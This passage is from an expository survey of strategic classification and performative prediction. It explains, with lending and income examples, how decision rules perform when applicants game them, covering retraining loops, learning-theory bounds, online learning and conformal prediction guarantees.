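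A real lender also learns only whether the people it approved repaid, which statisticians call the problem of selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies retraining under this limit. The limit makes no difference when the lender raises its threshold from 60, because comparing a threshold with higher ones takes only the records of people it approved. But a lender that started at 90 would refuse the ten sound borrowers from 60 to 69, never see that they would have repaid, and stay at 90.

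### A loop between two bad rules

Björkegren and colleagues simulate a case in which retraining does far more damage. An institution pays people according to three behaviours, and its loss is the squared difference between what it pays and what it should pay. The first behaviour predicts the right payment best and is the easiest to change. Half the people, chosen at random, find all three behaviours ten times easier to change than the other half. The institution fits an ordinary linear regression, publishes it, and refits it each round to the latest behaviour.

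| Rule | Weights on the three behaviours | Loss in training | Loss once implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3.01, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| After one refit | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| After two refits | 3.01, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Strategy-robust rule | 0.29, 0.50, −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

With a weight of 3 on the first behaviour, the better gamers raise that behaviour by about 30 and their payment by about 90, while the others raise their payment by about 9. The first behaviour then mostly measures gaming ability in the next round's data, so the regression drops it and puts large weights on the other two. People game those and stop gaming the first, which makes it look reliable again, so the regression puts weight on it again. After a thousand rounds the process still alternates between two bad rules, with losses of about 8,400 and 1,100.

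Ignoring the data and paying everyone the same amount would have given a loss of about 10 in this simulation, less than a hundredth of the loss from either retrained rule. The institution wouldn't see this in its training loss, which stays below 2. The strategy-robust rule has the highest training loss in the table but by far the lowest loss in use.

Training on all past rounds instead of only the latest one dampens the swings. In the online appendix to the published paper, Björkegren and colleagues report that the loss takes several rounds to settle at 7.19, close to the strategy-robust rule's 6.86. Keeping old data therefore removes most of the harm in this example, but only after early rounds with losses of 4,198 and 1,491. Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers to show a case where gaming matters a great deal, and they note that ordinary retraining sometimes converges.

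### Committing to use less of the data

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that an institution can do better than a stable rule by committing to give manipulable data less weight than the data seem to deserve. In their model an institution wants to match a decision, such as the size of a scholarship, to each person's natural score $\eta$. It publishes a linear rule with weight $\beta$ on the observed score $x$, and people respond with

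$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ now stands for a person's gaming ability and $m$ for how easy the score is to manipulate in general. This is the same kind of response as in the Nairobi model. Suppose that $m$ and the variances of $\eta$ and $\gamma$ all equal 1, that the two are uncorrelated, and that the rule's constant cancels the average amount of gaming. The expected squared error is then

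$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4.$$

The first term is the error from understating real differences between people. The second is the noise from gaming, which grows quickly with the weight, as it did when the Nairobi rules paid people for texts.

| Weight | How the institution arrives at it | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fits the rule to data from before anyone gamed | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Retrains until the rule is stable | 0.32 |
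| 0.59 | Commits to the best weight | 0.29 |
| 0 | Ignores the score | 1.00 |

At the stable weight, the institution makes the best use of the data it has, so a small change in the weight adds almost no error. But lowering the weight also reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative. For example, lowering the weight by 0.01 from its stable value adds about 0.0004 to the error because the institution uses the data less well, but removes about 0.0064 because the data are better. Frankel and Kartik describe this as a first-order gain and a second-order loss. They prove that the best weight in their model is below every positive stable weight.

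The institution keeps this gain only if it doesn't refit the weight to the data its rule produces. If it publishes a weight of 0.59, a regression on the resulting data gives 0.74. A routine refit would raise the weight, applicants would game more, and the rule would drift back towards 0.68. Similarly, the lender that publishes a threshold of 80 sees nobody between 60 and 79, so a threshold of 60 looks just as good in its data.

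Competition makes commitment harder. A bank that deliberately underuses credit scores is at a disadvantage to banks that use them fully, so Frankel and Kartik suggest reading the stable rule as a prediction of what a competitive market will do. Banks might then adopt the better rule only if a regulator required it.

As in Nairobi, the problem comes from differences in gaming ability. If everyone gamed equally, a stable rule would already be perfectly accurate and commitment would gain nothing. The conclusion can reverse if the institution values gaming ability itself, as a college might if students who are good at preparing for tests also do well in their courses. The improvement in this example, from 0.32 to 0.29, is much smaller than the improvement from retraining at all, but it can be far larger when the people with high natural scores are the worst at gaming.

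### Who adapts faster

So far we have assumed that applicants finish responding before the institution retrains. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when both sides learn over time. The side that adapts much faster becomes the follower, because it reaches its best response before the slower side moves again. If an email provider retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers lead, and they do best to write messages that will cause the provider to train a filter that favours them.

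Ride-sharing drivers have done something similar. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study by Möhlmann and Zalmanson in which drivers agreed to log off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged back on.

Both sides can be better off when the applicants lead. In one of their examples, an institution predicts an outcome from a feature by linear regression, and applicants as a group can raise the feature by up to some limit, say 3. The feature has a variance of 1 and a true weight of 1. If applicants raise it by $m$, an institution that refits quickly sets its weight to $1/(1+m^2)$, so each applicant's prediction rises by $m/(1+m^2)$. This gain is largest at $m=1$, where it is 0.5, so the applicants stop there. If the institution leads, it expects the full rise of 3 and publishes a weight of 0.1, and the applicants gain only 0.3.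 The institution's squared error, beyond what is unavoidable, is 0.5 when the applicants lead and 0.9 when it leads.

A weakness of this example is that the institution's formula has no constant. Everyone raises the feature by the same amount, so an institution could subtract the common rise and lose no accuracy. The paper's other example avoids this problem because only the unqualified applicants change their features. In simulations of that example, both sides did better with applicants leading when 10% or 50% of applicants were qualified and the limit was 2. The advantage disappeared when 90% were qualified or the limit was 1.

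The model also treats all applicants as one player. A single borrower among thousands has no influence on the lender's next refit, so a borrower who held back would be worse off, and any benefit from protecting the feature's weight would go to everyone else. The result therefore applies better to coordinated drivers than to loan applicants.

Applicants who come back many times have another reason to depart from the best response. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider people who accept a worse outcome now to mislead the institution and get a better one later. Their remedy is to slow the institution down. If people value each future round at a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, and the institution waits $D$ rounds before it uses what it sees, then misleading it can gain them at most

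$$\frac{\delta^D}{1-\delta}$$

in units of the most that a single round can pay. With $\delta=0.9$ and a delay of 44 rounds, this is about 0.1, so applicants have little to gain from straying far from their best response. The delay has a cost, since the institution keeps a poor rule for longer. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce that cost by updating in batches. Their advice to move slowly differs from the previous result because their institution wants to find the best rule it can publish as leader. A bank whose customers apply once every few years hardly needs the delay, whereas a marketplace whose sellers watch their rankings every day may.

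In practice, many institutions and many applicants adapt at the same time. Couto and colleagues note that only a few studies cover this repeated mutual adaptation. They describe a 2025 model by Saig and Rosenfeld in which a single institution retrains while its users change through natural selection. The users' success depends on how well the institution classifies them.

In their own model of lenders and borrowers who imitate successful peers, two situations can persist because no single lender gains by leaving either one. Suppose 80% of borrowers are sound, a repaid loan earns a lender 1 and a default costs it 2. If all lenders set a moderate threshold, unsound borrowers fake their applications and get loans, and the lenders earn 0.4 per applicant. A lender that became strict on its own would earn nothing, because sound borrowers have not yet made the extra effort that a strict lender requires.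 If all lenders are strict, sound borrowers do make that effort, fakers get no loans, and the lenders earn 0.8 per applicant. A lender that relaxed on its own would let the fakers back in and earn 0.4. Sound borrowers are worse off in one respect when lenders are strict, since they must make an effort that a moderate lender would not have required.

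## Learning guarantees when the response is known

An institution that knows how applicants respond can skip the trial and error of retraining. It can use old, ungamed records to estimate how each candidate rule would perform after publication, with the same kind of guarantee as an ordinary test error.

### Counting mistakes after the response

The strategic loss of a rule $f$ on a person with features $x$ and label $y$ is 1 if the rule gets the person wrong after their best response, and 0 otherwise:

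$$\ell^{\mathrm{str}}(f;(x,y)) = \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(\Delta_f(x)) \neq y \,\big].$$

In the Stackelberg model, the institution minimises the error on the induced distribution. When the response is known, this error can be written as an average over the original distribution $D$ that uses only original features, so old loans are enough to estimate it. To test a threshold of 80, the lender takes 10,000 old loans, raises every score between 60 and 80 to 80, and counts the mistakes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the resulting error rate is almost certain to be within two percentage points of the error after publication.

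The usual way to choose a rule is to minimise plain error on the old records, but this can fail badly when people respond to the rule. *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example with three profiles, which we can read as having no, one or two bank accounts. Half the applicants have no account and will default, half have one and will repay, and nobody has two. Anyone can open one more account before applying, but only one. The rule with no errors on the old records approves people with one account and refuses people with none. Once the lender publishes it, everyone without an account opens one, and half the decisions are wrong. Approving only people with two accounts gives no errors, because the applicants who will repay can open a second account and the others can only reach one. Minimising plain error would not select this rule, since it would have refused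 every old borrower, but minimising strategic loss would, because strategic loss takes account of how applicants respond.

Zhang and Conitzer therefore minimise strategic loss on the sample instead. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm did the same for separable costs when it added 20 points to each of six old scores. For a yes-or-no decision, the institution needs to know only which profiles each applicant can reach at a cost below the value of approval, not the costs themselves.

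### How much data the institution needs

Choosing among many rules takes more data than testing one, because the more rules the institution tries, the more likely one of them is to fit the old records by luck. The VC dimension of a family of rules measures this risk. It is the largest number of people for whom the family can produce every possible pattern of approvals and refusals. For thresholds on a single score it is 1, because no threshold can approve one person and refuse another with a higher score.

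A published threshold of 80 approves the same people as a threshold of 60 would if nobody gamed. Zhang and Conitzer replace every rule in the family with its ungamed equivalent in this way, and ordinary learning theory then applies. If $d$ is the VC dimension of the new family, the number of old records the institution needs is

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

With that many records, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the rule with the lowest strategic loss on the sample will have an error after publication within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any rule in the family could achieve. The notation $O$ leaves out a constant factor. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as much data, whereas making the risk of failure $\delta$ much smaller takes little extra data. Zhang and Conitzer also prove that no method can achieve this guarantee with fewer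 records, apart from the constant.

If some rule makes no mistakes, $\varepsilon$ replaces $\varepsilon^2$ in the sample-size bound, up to a logarithmic factor. The running example is such a case, and the number of loans needed can be computed exactly. The lender sets the cutoff at the lowest score among past borrowers who repaid, plus 20. This rule's error exceeds 1% only if none of the old loans had a score between 60 and 61, which has probability $0.99^n$ for $n$ loans. With 688 loans, that probability is below one in a thousand.

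The new family can be simpler than the old one. Suppose people can hide savings but not invent them, and a charity wants to help people with low savings. Anyone richer than an approved person can pose as that person, so any rule the charity publishes works as a cut-off on true savings, and $d$ is 1 even if the charity considers every possible rule. However, the people approved are those above the cut-off, and the charity wants to help those with low savings.

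*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) defines the strategic VC dimension as the VC dimension of a family of rules after people respond. Its model lets people value approval differently, and some may want to be refused, as some workers without sick leave preferred not to qualify for a COVID-19 test. For separable costs, the strategic VC dimension is at most 2 for any family of rules. For linear rules on $p$ features, it is at most $p+1$, the same as without gaming, provided that any given change of features costs everyone the same.

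If each person has their own cost function, the strategic VC dimension of linear rules can be infinite with only two features, and then no amount of data is enough to guarantee learning. For any number of applicants, the proof places one point on a circle for every possible pattern of approvals. Each applicant can reach a polygon whose corners are the points for the patterns that approve them. A straight boundary that cuts off a single point then approves exactly the applicants who can reach that point, so every pattern has a linear rule that produces it.

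People in Nairobi differed a great deal in gaming ability, but the bound for linear rules still holds under Björkegren and colleagues' model of those differences. They gave each person a single number that scales all of that person's costs together, which for a yes-or-no decision is equivalent to people valuing approval differently. The harder problem is that Sundaram and colleagues' method needs this number for every person in the training data, and nobody in Nairobi could observe it.

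### Counting the moves open to applicants

In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) ask when a family of decision rules that is learnable without gaming stays learnable with it. They represent the possible moves as a graph, with a node for each profile and an arrow to every profile that someone there could adopt. If no profile has more than $k$ arrows leading out, every learnable family stays learnable, and a family with VC dimension $d$ has VC dimension at most about $d\log(kd)$ after people respond.

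The proof is a counting argument. Each of $n$ people can end up in at most $k+1$ profiles, including their own, so the decisions on all of them depend only on how the rule treats at most $n(k+1)$ profiles. By a standard lemma, the family can treat that many profiles in at most roughly $(nk)^d$ ways. Producing every pattern of approvals on the $n$ people would take $2^n$ ways, which is more than $(nk)^d$ once $n$ exceeds roughly $d\log(kd)$.

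Allowing more moves therefore requires little extra data. For a family with $d=10$, a careful version of this count shows that the new VC dimension is at most 78 if everyone has 10 possible moves and at most 153 if everyone has 1,000. Cohen and colleagues also construct families for which the factor of $\log k$ is unavoidable.

When the score is continuous, everyone has infinitely many possible moves, and learnability can fail. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, construct a family of rules on the number line that has a VC dimension of 1 but becomes unlearnable when everyone can move a fixed distance. In a simplified version, people stand at $1\tfrac13$, $2\tfrac13$, $3\tfrac13$ and so on, and can move by a third. For every group of these people, one rule approves a single point near each member, shifted by a tiny amount unique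 to that group. No two rules approve the same point, so the VC dimension is 1 when nobody moves. Once people can move, every group has a rule that approves exactly its members, so the family is unlearnable.

No lender would use such rules. Filmus and colleagues prove that learnability returns if one formula describes the rules and another describes which features each person can reach, where both have a fixed number of parameters and use only arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. This condition covers linear rules, common neural networks and the usual measures of distance. Learnability therefore fails because of contrived families rather than gaming itself.

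All these bounds require records that nobody has gamed, which a lender that has published its rule for years doesn't have. It could get some by approving everyone for a while, since applicants would then have no reason to change their features, but in the running example 60% of those loans would default.

### Applicants who arrive one by one

The bounds also assume that future applicants come from the same original population as the old records. Online learning drops this assumption. Applicants arrive one at a time, possibly in the worst order for the institution, which can publish a new rule before each arrival. The institution can't guarantee a low error on every sequence, so the usual measure is regret, the number of mistakes it makes minus the number the best fixed rule would have made.

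This leaves open how applicants would have behaved under that fixed rule. Ordinary regret keeps the features they actually presented. Stackelberg regret lets each of them respond afresh:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell^{\mathrm{str}}(f_t;(x_t,y_t)) \;-\; \min_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell^{\mathrm{str}}(f;(x_t,y_t)).$$

The lender that raised its threshold from 60 to 70 by retraining has no ordinary regret, because no other threshold would have produced fewer than its 10 mistakes per hundred applicants on the records it collected. Its Stackelberg regret is 10 per hundred, because publishing a threshold of 80 would have led to no mistakes.

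Chen, Liu and Podimata (2020) prove in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* that the two goals can be incompatible, using an example with two rules and four kinds of applicant.

| Published rule | Its mistakes | Mistakes the other rule would make on the same presented features |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% |
| B | 25% | 90% |

Rule A is better once people respond, but an institution that publishes it collects data in which B looks four times as accurate. If the institution switches to B, B also looks better in the new data, and the institution makes five more mistakes per hundred applicants for as long as it uses B. Any method with low ordinary regret ends up choosing B here. Minimizing one kind of regret doesn't always conflict with minimizing the other, since a threshold of 80 has no regret of either kind in the running example.

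*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) introduced Stackelberg regret to this field. In its model, the institution sees the features people present and, afterwards, their labels, but not their true features or individual costs. The paper assumes that only people with bad labels game the rule, that they want a higher score rather than a pass, and that their costs behave like squared distance. These assumptions make the institution's loss a convex function of the rule, so the institution can keep improving the rule in small steps without getting stuck at a suboptimal one.

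Chen and colleagues keep the yes-or-no decision and assume that the institution knows how far people can move. Someone who presents a profile must have started within that distance of it, so under any other rule they would have presented a profile within twice that distance. The institution can therefore work out what decision they would have received under any rule whose boundary is more than twice that distance from the profile they presented, without trying the rule. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, point out that the resulting bound depends on the data and can become useless on the worst sequences.

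The guarantees are more concrete when the family of rules is finite and the graph of moves is known. Suppose one rule in the family makes no errors once people respond to it. Without gaming, an institution can follow the majority of the rules that have not yet made a mistake. Each error then eliminates at least half of them, so 1,000 rules allow at most nine errors. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) shows that this method can keep making errors indefinitely when people respond. Suppose each rule approves a different profile, and a sound applicant could move to any of them. No profile is approved by a majority of the rules, so the institution approves nothing and wrongly refuses the applicant. Each rule on its own would have approved the applicant, so the institution eliminates none of the rules and makes the same error with the next such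 applicant.

Their remedy is to approve a profile if at least $1/(k+2)$ of the surviving rules do. After a wrong approval, the institution eliminates all the rules that approved the presented profile, which is at least that share. After a wrong refusal, none of the $k+1$ profiles open to the applicant had that much support, so at least $1/(k+2)$ of the rules refuse all of them, and the institution eliminates those. The number of mistakes is then at most

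$$(k+2)\ln|H|,$$

where $|H|$ is the number of rules. With 1,000 rules and 10 moves each, that is 82 mistakes. Here the institution learns faster by being lenient, whereas Attias and colleagues advised caution when people really improve.

If no rule is perfect, Ahmadi and colleagues' bound becomes much weaker, because it multiplies the best rule's mistakes by $e(k+2)$. With $k=10$ moves, the factor is about 33, so if the best rule errs on 5% of applicants, the bound exceeds 100%. The institution can remove this factor by drawing a rule at random and revealing it before the applicant responds. Hutton and colleagues show that mistakes beyond the best rule's then grow no faster than $\sqrt{T\log|H|}$, the same rate as without gaming. For $T=10{,}000$ applicants and $|H|=1{,}000$ rules, that is about 260 extra mistakes, leaving out constants, compared with about 2,000 under the previous bound.

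| Source | What the institution sees | What it knows about the response |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Presented features, then the label | The general form of the costs |
| Chen and colleagues | Presented features, then the label | The greatest distance anyone can move |
| Ahmadi and colleagues; Hutton and colleagues | Presented features, then the label | Every possible move |
| Cohen and colleagues, simplest setting | True features first, then the label | Every possible move |

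Seeing people's true features before choosing a rule can greatly reduce an institution's mistakes. Cohen and colleagues show that an institution that does so makes only about $\log k$ times as many mistakes as in ordinary online learning. If it sees only the presented features, and only after choosing the rule, any method that doesn't randomise makes about $k$ times as many.

Some rules also leave people gaming indefinitely. Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, give an algorithm that, under certain conditions, limits both the number of mistakes and the number of times anyone games. The earlier strategic perceptron limits only the mistakes. In tests that included data from a lending platform, the new algorithm generally led to fewer mistakes and less gaming. It requires the cost per unit of distance to be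 known, as does the method in *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025).

### Unknown moves and unseen labels

The guarantees are much weaker when the possible moves are unknown and differ between people. Hutton and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Shao and colleagues that the number of mistakes must then grow in proportion to the number of rules rather than to its logarithm. With 1,000 rules, the institution may do little better than try them one by one.

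Cohen and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the true graph is on a list of candidates and that the institution sees each applicant's true file first. To learn where people can move, the institution publishes a rule that approves every file except the applicant's true one, and observes which file the applicant switches to. It then picks the graph with the fewest arrows that fits all the observed moves, together with a rule that makes no mistakes under that graph. The extra data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The method would be hard to use in lending, because the lender would have to announce that it will accept any file except the applicant's real one.

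*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who can't see the current rule and respond to past ones instead. In this setting, two standard online learning methods can keep making mistakes indefinitely, even when a perfect rule exists.

Most of these results also assume that the institution learns the label of everyone it refuses, but a lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. When only accepted cases are labelled, learning theorists call the problem apple tasting, because you find out whether an apple is good only by eating it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that, without gaming, any family of rules learnable online with all the labels is also learnable in this setting. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (2023) was the first work to combine this restriction with strategic applicants.

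One of Hutton and colleagues' algorithms suits lenders well. It assumes that at least one of the candidate rules is perfect. It approves a small random share of applicants regardless of their files, about 2.6% with 10,000 applicants and 1,000 candidate rules. Those applicants have no reason to game, so the lender sees their true files, and it later learns whether they repaid. The algorithm eliminates rules using only this evidence, so it never needs to know whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

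### A certificate for the wrong reach

The guarantee depends on how accurate the response model is. Suppose the lender tests a threshold of 80 on its 10,000 old loans, assuming that a point costs 0.05 and that people can therefore raise their scores by 20 points. It finds no mistakes and certifies an error below 2%. If a point actually costs 0.04, people can raise their scores by 25 points. Everyone between 55 and 60 then moves up to 80, gets a loan and defaults, so 5% of decisions are wrong. Testing on a million old loans would also have shown no mistakes, because the lender would have added the same 20 points to each score.

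By an inequality from Cohen and colleagues, the true error is at most the error the model predicts plus the share of applicants whose possible moves the model gets wrong. Here the model gets everyone's moves wrong by five points, so the inequality allows an error of 100%. The relevant share is the 5% of applicants whose decisions change as a result, but the lender can't calculate it without knowing the true reach.

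The lender could find the mistake in its first year's records if applicants followed the model in every other respect. If the true reach were 25 points, a fifth of the borrowers who present exactly 80 would default, though the lender expected none to. If it were shorter than 20 points, some applicants would still present scores just above 60, where the lender expected nobody. In either case, the empty band below the threshold would be exactly as wide as the true reach. Jagadeesan and colleagues found no such band in real credit scores, so a real lender couldn't measure the reach this way.

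## Guarantees when only the size of the response is bounded

A lender that can't measure how much applicants will raise their scores can't use old loans to predict how a threshold will perform. It can still get a guarantee if it collects data after publishing the rule, or if it knows a limit on how much applicants' behaviour changes when the rule changes. Many recent results build on conformal prediction, a method that produces a set of possible answers guaranteed to contain the true answer at a rate the user chooses.

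### Conformal prediction

Suppose a lender has a formula that predicts an applicant's monthly income from their file. It also has 99 old files that it didn't use to build the formula, and it knows the true income for each. It works out how far the formula missed on each file, sorts the misses by size and takes the 90th smallest, say $900. It then gives every new applicant a range from $900 below the prediction to $900 above it. This range has at least a 90% chance of containing the applicant's true income.

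The proof only requires counting. If the new applicant comes from the same population as the other 99, the new miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the misses are ranked by size. The range contains the true income if the new miss is among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even for a bad formula, because larger misses make the range wider.

In general, the method needs a score $s(x,y)$ for how badly an answer $y$ fits the features $x$. In the income example, this is the size of the miss. With $n$ old cases and an allowed failure rate $\alpha$, the lender sets $t$ to the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest score and gives each new applicant the set

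$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le t\,\}.$$

For a yes-or-no label, the set can be "will repay", "will default" or both. A set with both labels is always right but gives the lender no information, so a guarantee is useful only if the method doesn't return both labels too often.

The counting argument fails if applicants respond to the formula. Suppose the prediction errors before publication were spread evenly from $1,000 too low to $1,000 too high, and that after publication everyone raises their predicted income by $500. The range of $900 on either side of the prediction then contains the true income of only 70% of applicants.

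Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that conformal prediction can in theory work even when the population changes. Their version weights each ordering of the cases by its probability instead of treating all orderings as equally likely. This requires knowing the joint distribution of all the data, and the number of orderings grows so fast that 20 old files and one new one already have about $5\times10^{19}$. They derive practical versions for cases where a learning system picks its own next data points, because the system's designer knows what caused the change, whereas a lender doesn't know how its applicants choose their responses.

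### Which population the guarantee covers

| Population | What the lender needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The one that a deployed rule has already produced | New cases with known outcomes, from after deployment | The rule or the population changes again |
| The one that a new rule will produce | A limit on how applicants might respond | The limit is too low |
| The one at a stable rule, which retraining approaches | A limit on the response, and enough data to get close to the stable rule | The limit is too low, or the stable rule is a poor one |

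For a rule already in use, the lender needs only fresh data. In the income example, it publishes the formula, waits for people to respond, and checks the true incomes of 99 new applicants. The 90th smallest miss will be about $1,300, and a range of that size covers 90% of applicants again. Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that the usual conformal guarantee applies here without loss, because the 99 files and the next applicant come from the same induced distribution. The lender doesn't need to know manipulation costs or assume any limit on people's responses.

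The same is true of an ordinary error rate. If the lender publishes a threshold of 80 and tests it on 10,000 applicants who have already responded to it, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the distribution that the threshold induces. If the lender had assumed people could raise their scores by 20 points when they could raise them by 25, it would see the resulting 5% of wrong decisions in this sample.

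This guarantee no longer holds when the lender changes the rule. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if a lender calibrates a new formula on data collected under the old one, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two populations, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event. If that distance is 0.03, a 90% guarantee becomes an 87% one.

Publishing the ranges can change the decision rule. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's model, people respond to the prediction formula, not to the width of the range. But if the lender bases its loans on the lower end of the range, widening the range from $900 to $1,300 changes who gets a loan and gives people a reason to respond again.

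The population may also keep changing while the rule stays the same, as advice about the rule spreads. Perdomo and colleagues' model does not allow for this. In the more general model in *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), the next population depends on both the rule and the current population, so a sample from the first month after publication may be out of date a year later.

A lender can watch for this. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) studies monitors that raise an alarm when a model's current error is too high compared with its error on data from before deployment. For a published rule, the comparison data should come from after people have responded. Otherwise, gaming caused by the publication may set off the alarm. If the lender retrains in response to an alarm, the population changes again and the lender needs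 a new sample.

### Covering a family of responses

To get a guarantee before publication, the lender has to consider what people might do. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, start from a family $\mathcal D$ of possible responses, each of which turns a person's original features $x$ into new features $\Delta(x)$. For every old case, they compute the worst score that any response in the family could produce:

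$$S_i = \max_{\Delta\in\mathcal D} s(\Delta(x_i), y_i).$$

They then choose the threshold $t$ from these worst scores in the usual way. The result is

$$\Pr\big[\,y \in C(\Delta(x)) \text{ for every } \Delta\in\mathcal D\,\big] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The proof uses the same counting argument as before. Each person has a single worst score, and if the original people come from one population, the new person's worst score is equally likely to have any rank.

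In the income example, suppose the lender believes that nobody can raise their predicted income by more than $500. The worst miss for each old file is the larger of its original miss and the miss after a $500 rise. The 90th smallest of these is about $1,300, which is the range the lender would have found after publication if everyone had raised their prediction by $500. The lender can narrow this by first subtracting $250 from every prediction, so that the subtraction and a person's response together change the prediction by at most $250 in either direction. The range is then $1,150 either way.

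The guarantee holds on average over possible samples of old cases, so a lender with an unlucky sample could get lower coverage. Csillag and colleagues also prove a version for a single sample. With 1,000 independent old cases and a target of 90%, the lender can be 95% confident that the true coverage is at least 86%.

The main difficulty is choosing the family. Csillag and colleagues suggest starting with the usual best response and raising the manipulation cost in stages, so that the family runs from full gaming to none. They also simulate people who repeatedly look at a few small random changes and take the best, with more repetitions representing more effort. Either way, the responses may depend on the score $s$ but not on the final threshold $t$, because the lender must fix the family before it can compute $t$. If people will also react to $t$, the family must include their responses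 to every value $t$ might take.

The experiments used real records with simulated responses. Simulated students tried to keep "will drop out" out of their prediction sets, and simulated spammers tried to keep "spam" out of theirs. The target was 90% coverage.

| Data | Base model | Ordinary conformal coverage | Strategic coverage | Labels added to the average set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student dropout | Ordinary | 57% | 90% | 1.08 |
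| Student dropout | Retrained on responses | 76% | 91% | 0.52 |
| Spam | Ordinary | 15% | 91% | 1.06 |
| Spam | Retrained on responses | 40% | 90% | 0.38 |

The method reached its target, but the sets became much larger with the ordinary spam model. There are only two labels, spam and not spam, so an average growth of 1.06 labels means at least a fifth of the sets contained both. Retraining the base model on simulated responses reduced the growth considerably, much as subtracting $250 narrowed the income range.

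The guarantee holds if people make less effort than the family allows for, but it can fail if they make more. In the income example, if people can raise their predictions by $1,000 instead of $500, the range of $1,300 covers only 65% of them. In simulations, Csillag and colleagues found that a family allowing for enough effort also protected against greater effort, because the extra steps no longer changed much.

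Csillag and colleagues also prove that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between a person's true response and the nearest response in the modelled family, averaged over people. This bound is weak when responses are not random. If the family contains only a rise of exactly $500 and everyone raises their prediction by $501, the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees no coverage, although coverage actually falls by only about a twentieth of a percentage point. They therefore recommend adding some randomness to the modelled responses.

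Coverage can average 90% and still differ widely between groups. Suppose only a fifth of applicants know how to raise their predicted income by $500. A range based on fresh data would extend about $944 either side of the prediction, and would cover 94% of applicants who don't game and 72% of those who do. Csillag and colleagues can guarantee the coverage rate for each group by calibrating on each separately, but the lender has to know which group each applicant belongs to.

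### Loosening a threshold in steps

A lender can also start with a very strict rule and relax it gradually, checking the results at each step. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, turn this into an algorithm with a guarantee for every rule along the way. It applies to any rule with a single setting $\lambda$, provided that raising $\lambda$ makes the rule more cautious and never increases losses, and that some value of $\lambda$, such as one that refuses everyone, causes no losses.

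In each round the lender deploys its current setting $\lambda_{\text{prev}}$, collects $n$ new cases, and looks for the least cautious $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\hat R(\lambda_{\text{prev}},\lambda) \;+\; c \;+\; \tau\,(\lambda_{\text{prev}}-\lambda) \;\le\; \alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the highest loss the lender will accept, and $\hat R(\lambda_{\text{prev}},\lambda)$ is the average loss that $\lambda$ would have caused on the cases collected under $\lambda_{\text{prev}}$. The margin $c$ allows for sampling error. With 2,000 cases and a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure per round, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.4 percentage points. Li and colleagues use sharper bounds. The last term allows for people's response to the new setting and grows with the size of the step.

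Suppose the lender with scores from 0 to 100 wants no more than 5% of all applicants to get a loan and then default. It doesn't know how far applicants can raise their scores, but it assumes that everyone can raise them by the same amount and that each point on the scale holds at most 1% of applicants. Lowering the threshold by a point can then let in additional defaulters making up at most 1% of applicants, so the lender sets $\tau$ to one percentage point per point of score. It allows one percentage point for sampling error and starts at a threshold of 100, which it is sure no defaulter can reach. Since it sees no defaults there, it has four percentage points left and lowers the threshold to 96.

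| Round | Threshold if people can climb 20 points | Defaulters with loans | Threshold if people can climb 25 points | Defaulters with loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 0% | 96 | 0% |
| 2 | 92 | 0% | 92 | 0% |
| 3 | 88 | 0% | 88 | 0% |
| 4 | 84 | 0% | 84 | 1% |
| 5 | 80 | 0% | 81 | 4% |
| 6 | 76 | 4% | 81 | 4% |

These figures treat the sample averages as exact. In both cases the lender stops once defaulters with loans make up 4% of applicants, because the sampling margin uses up the remaining percentage point. The lender never exceeds its limit. It doesn't need to estimate how far people can climb, but it does need to know how many potential defaulters are at the edge of people's reach.

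The limit covers only defaults, not sound borrowers who are refused. If the threshold is 96 and people can climb 20 points, the lender refuses the sound borrowers between 60 and 76, who are 16% of applicants. Each round also has to last until the lender knows who has repaid, so six rounds of one-year loans would take six years.

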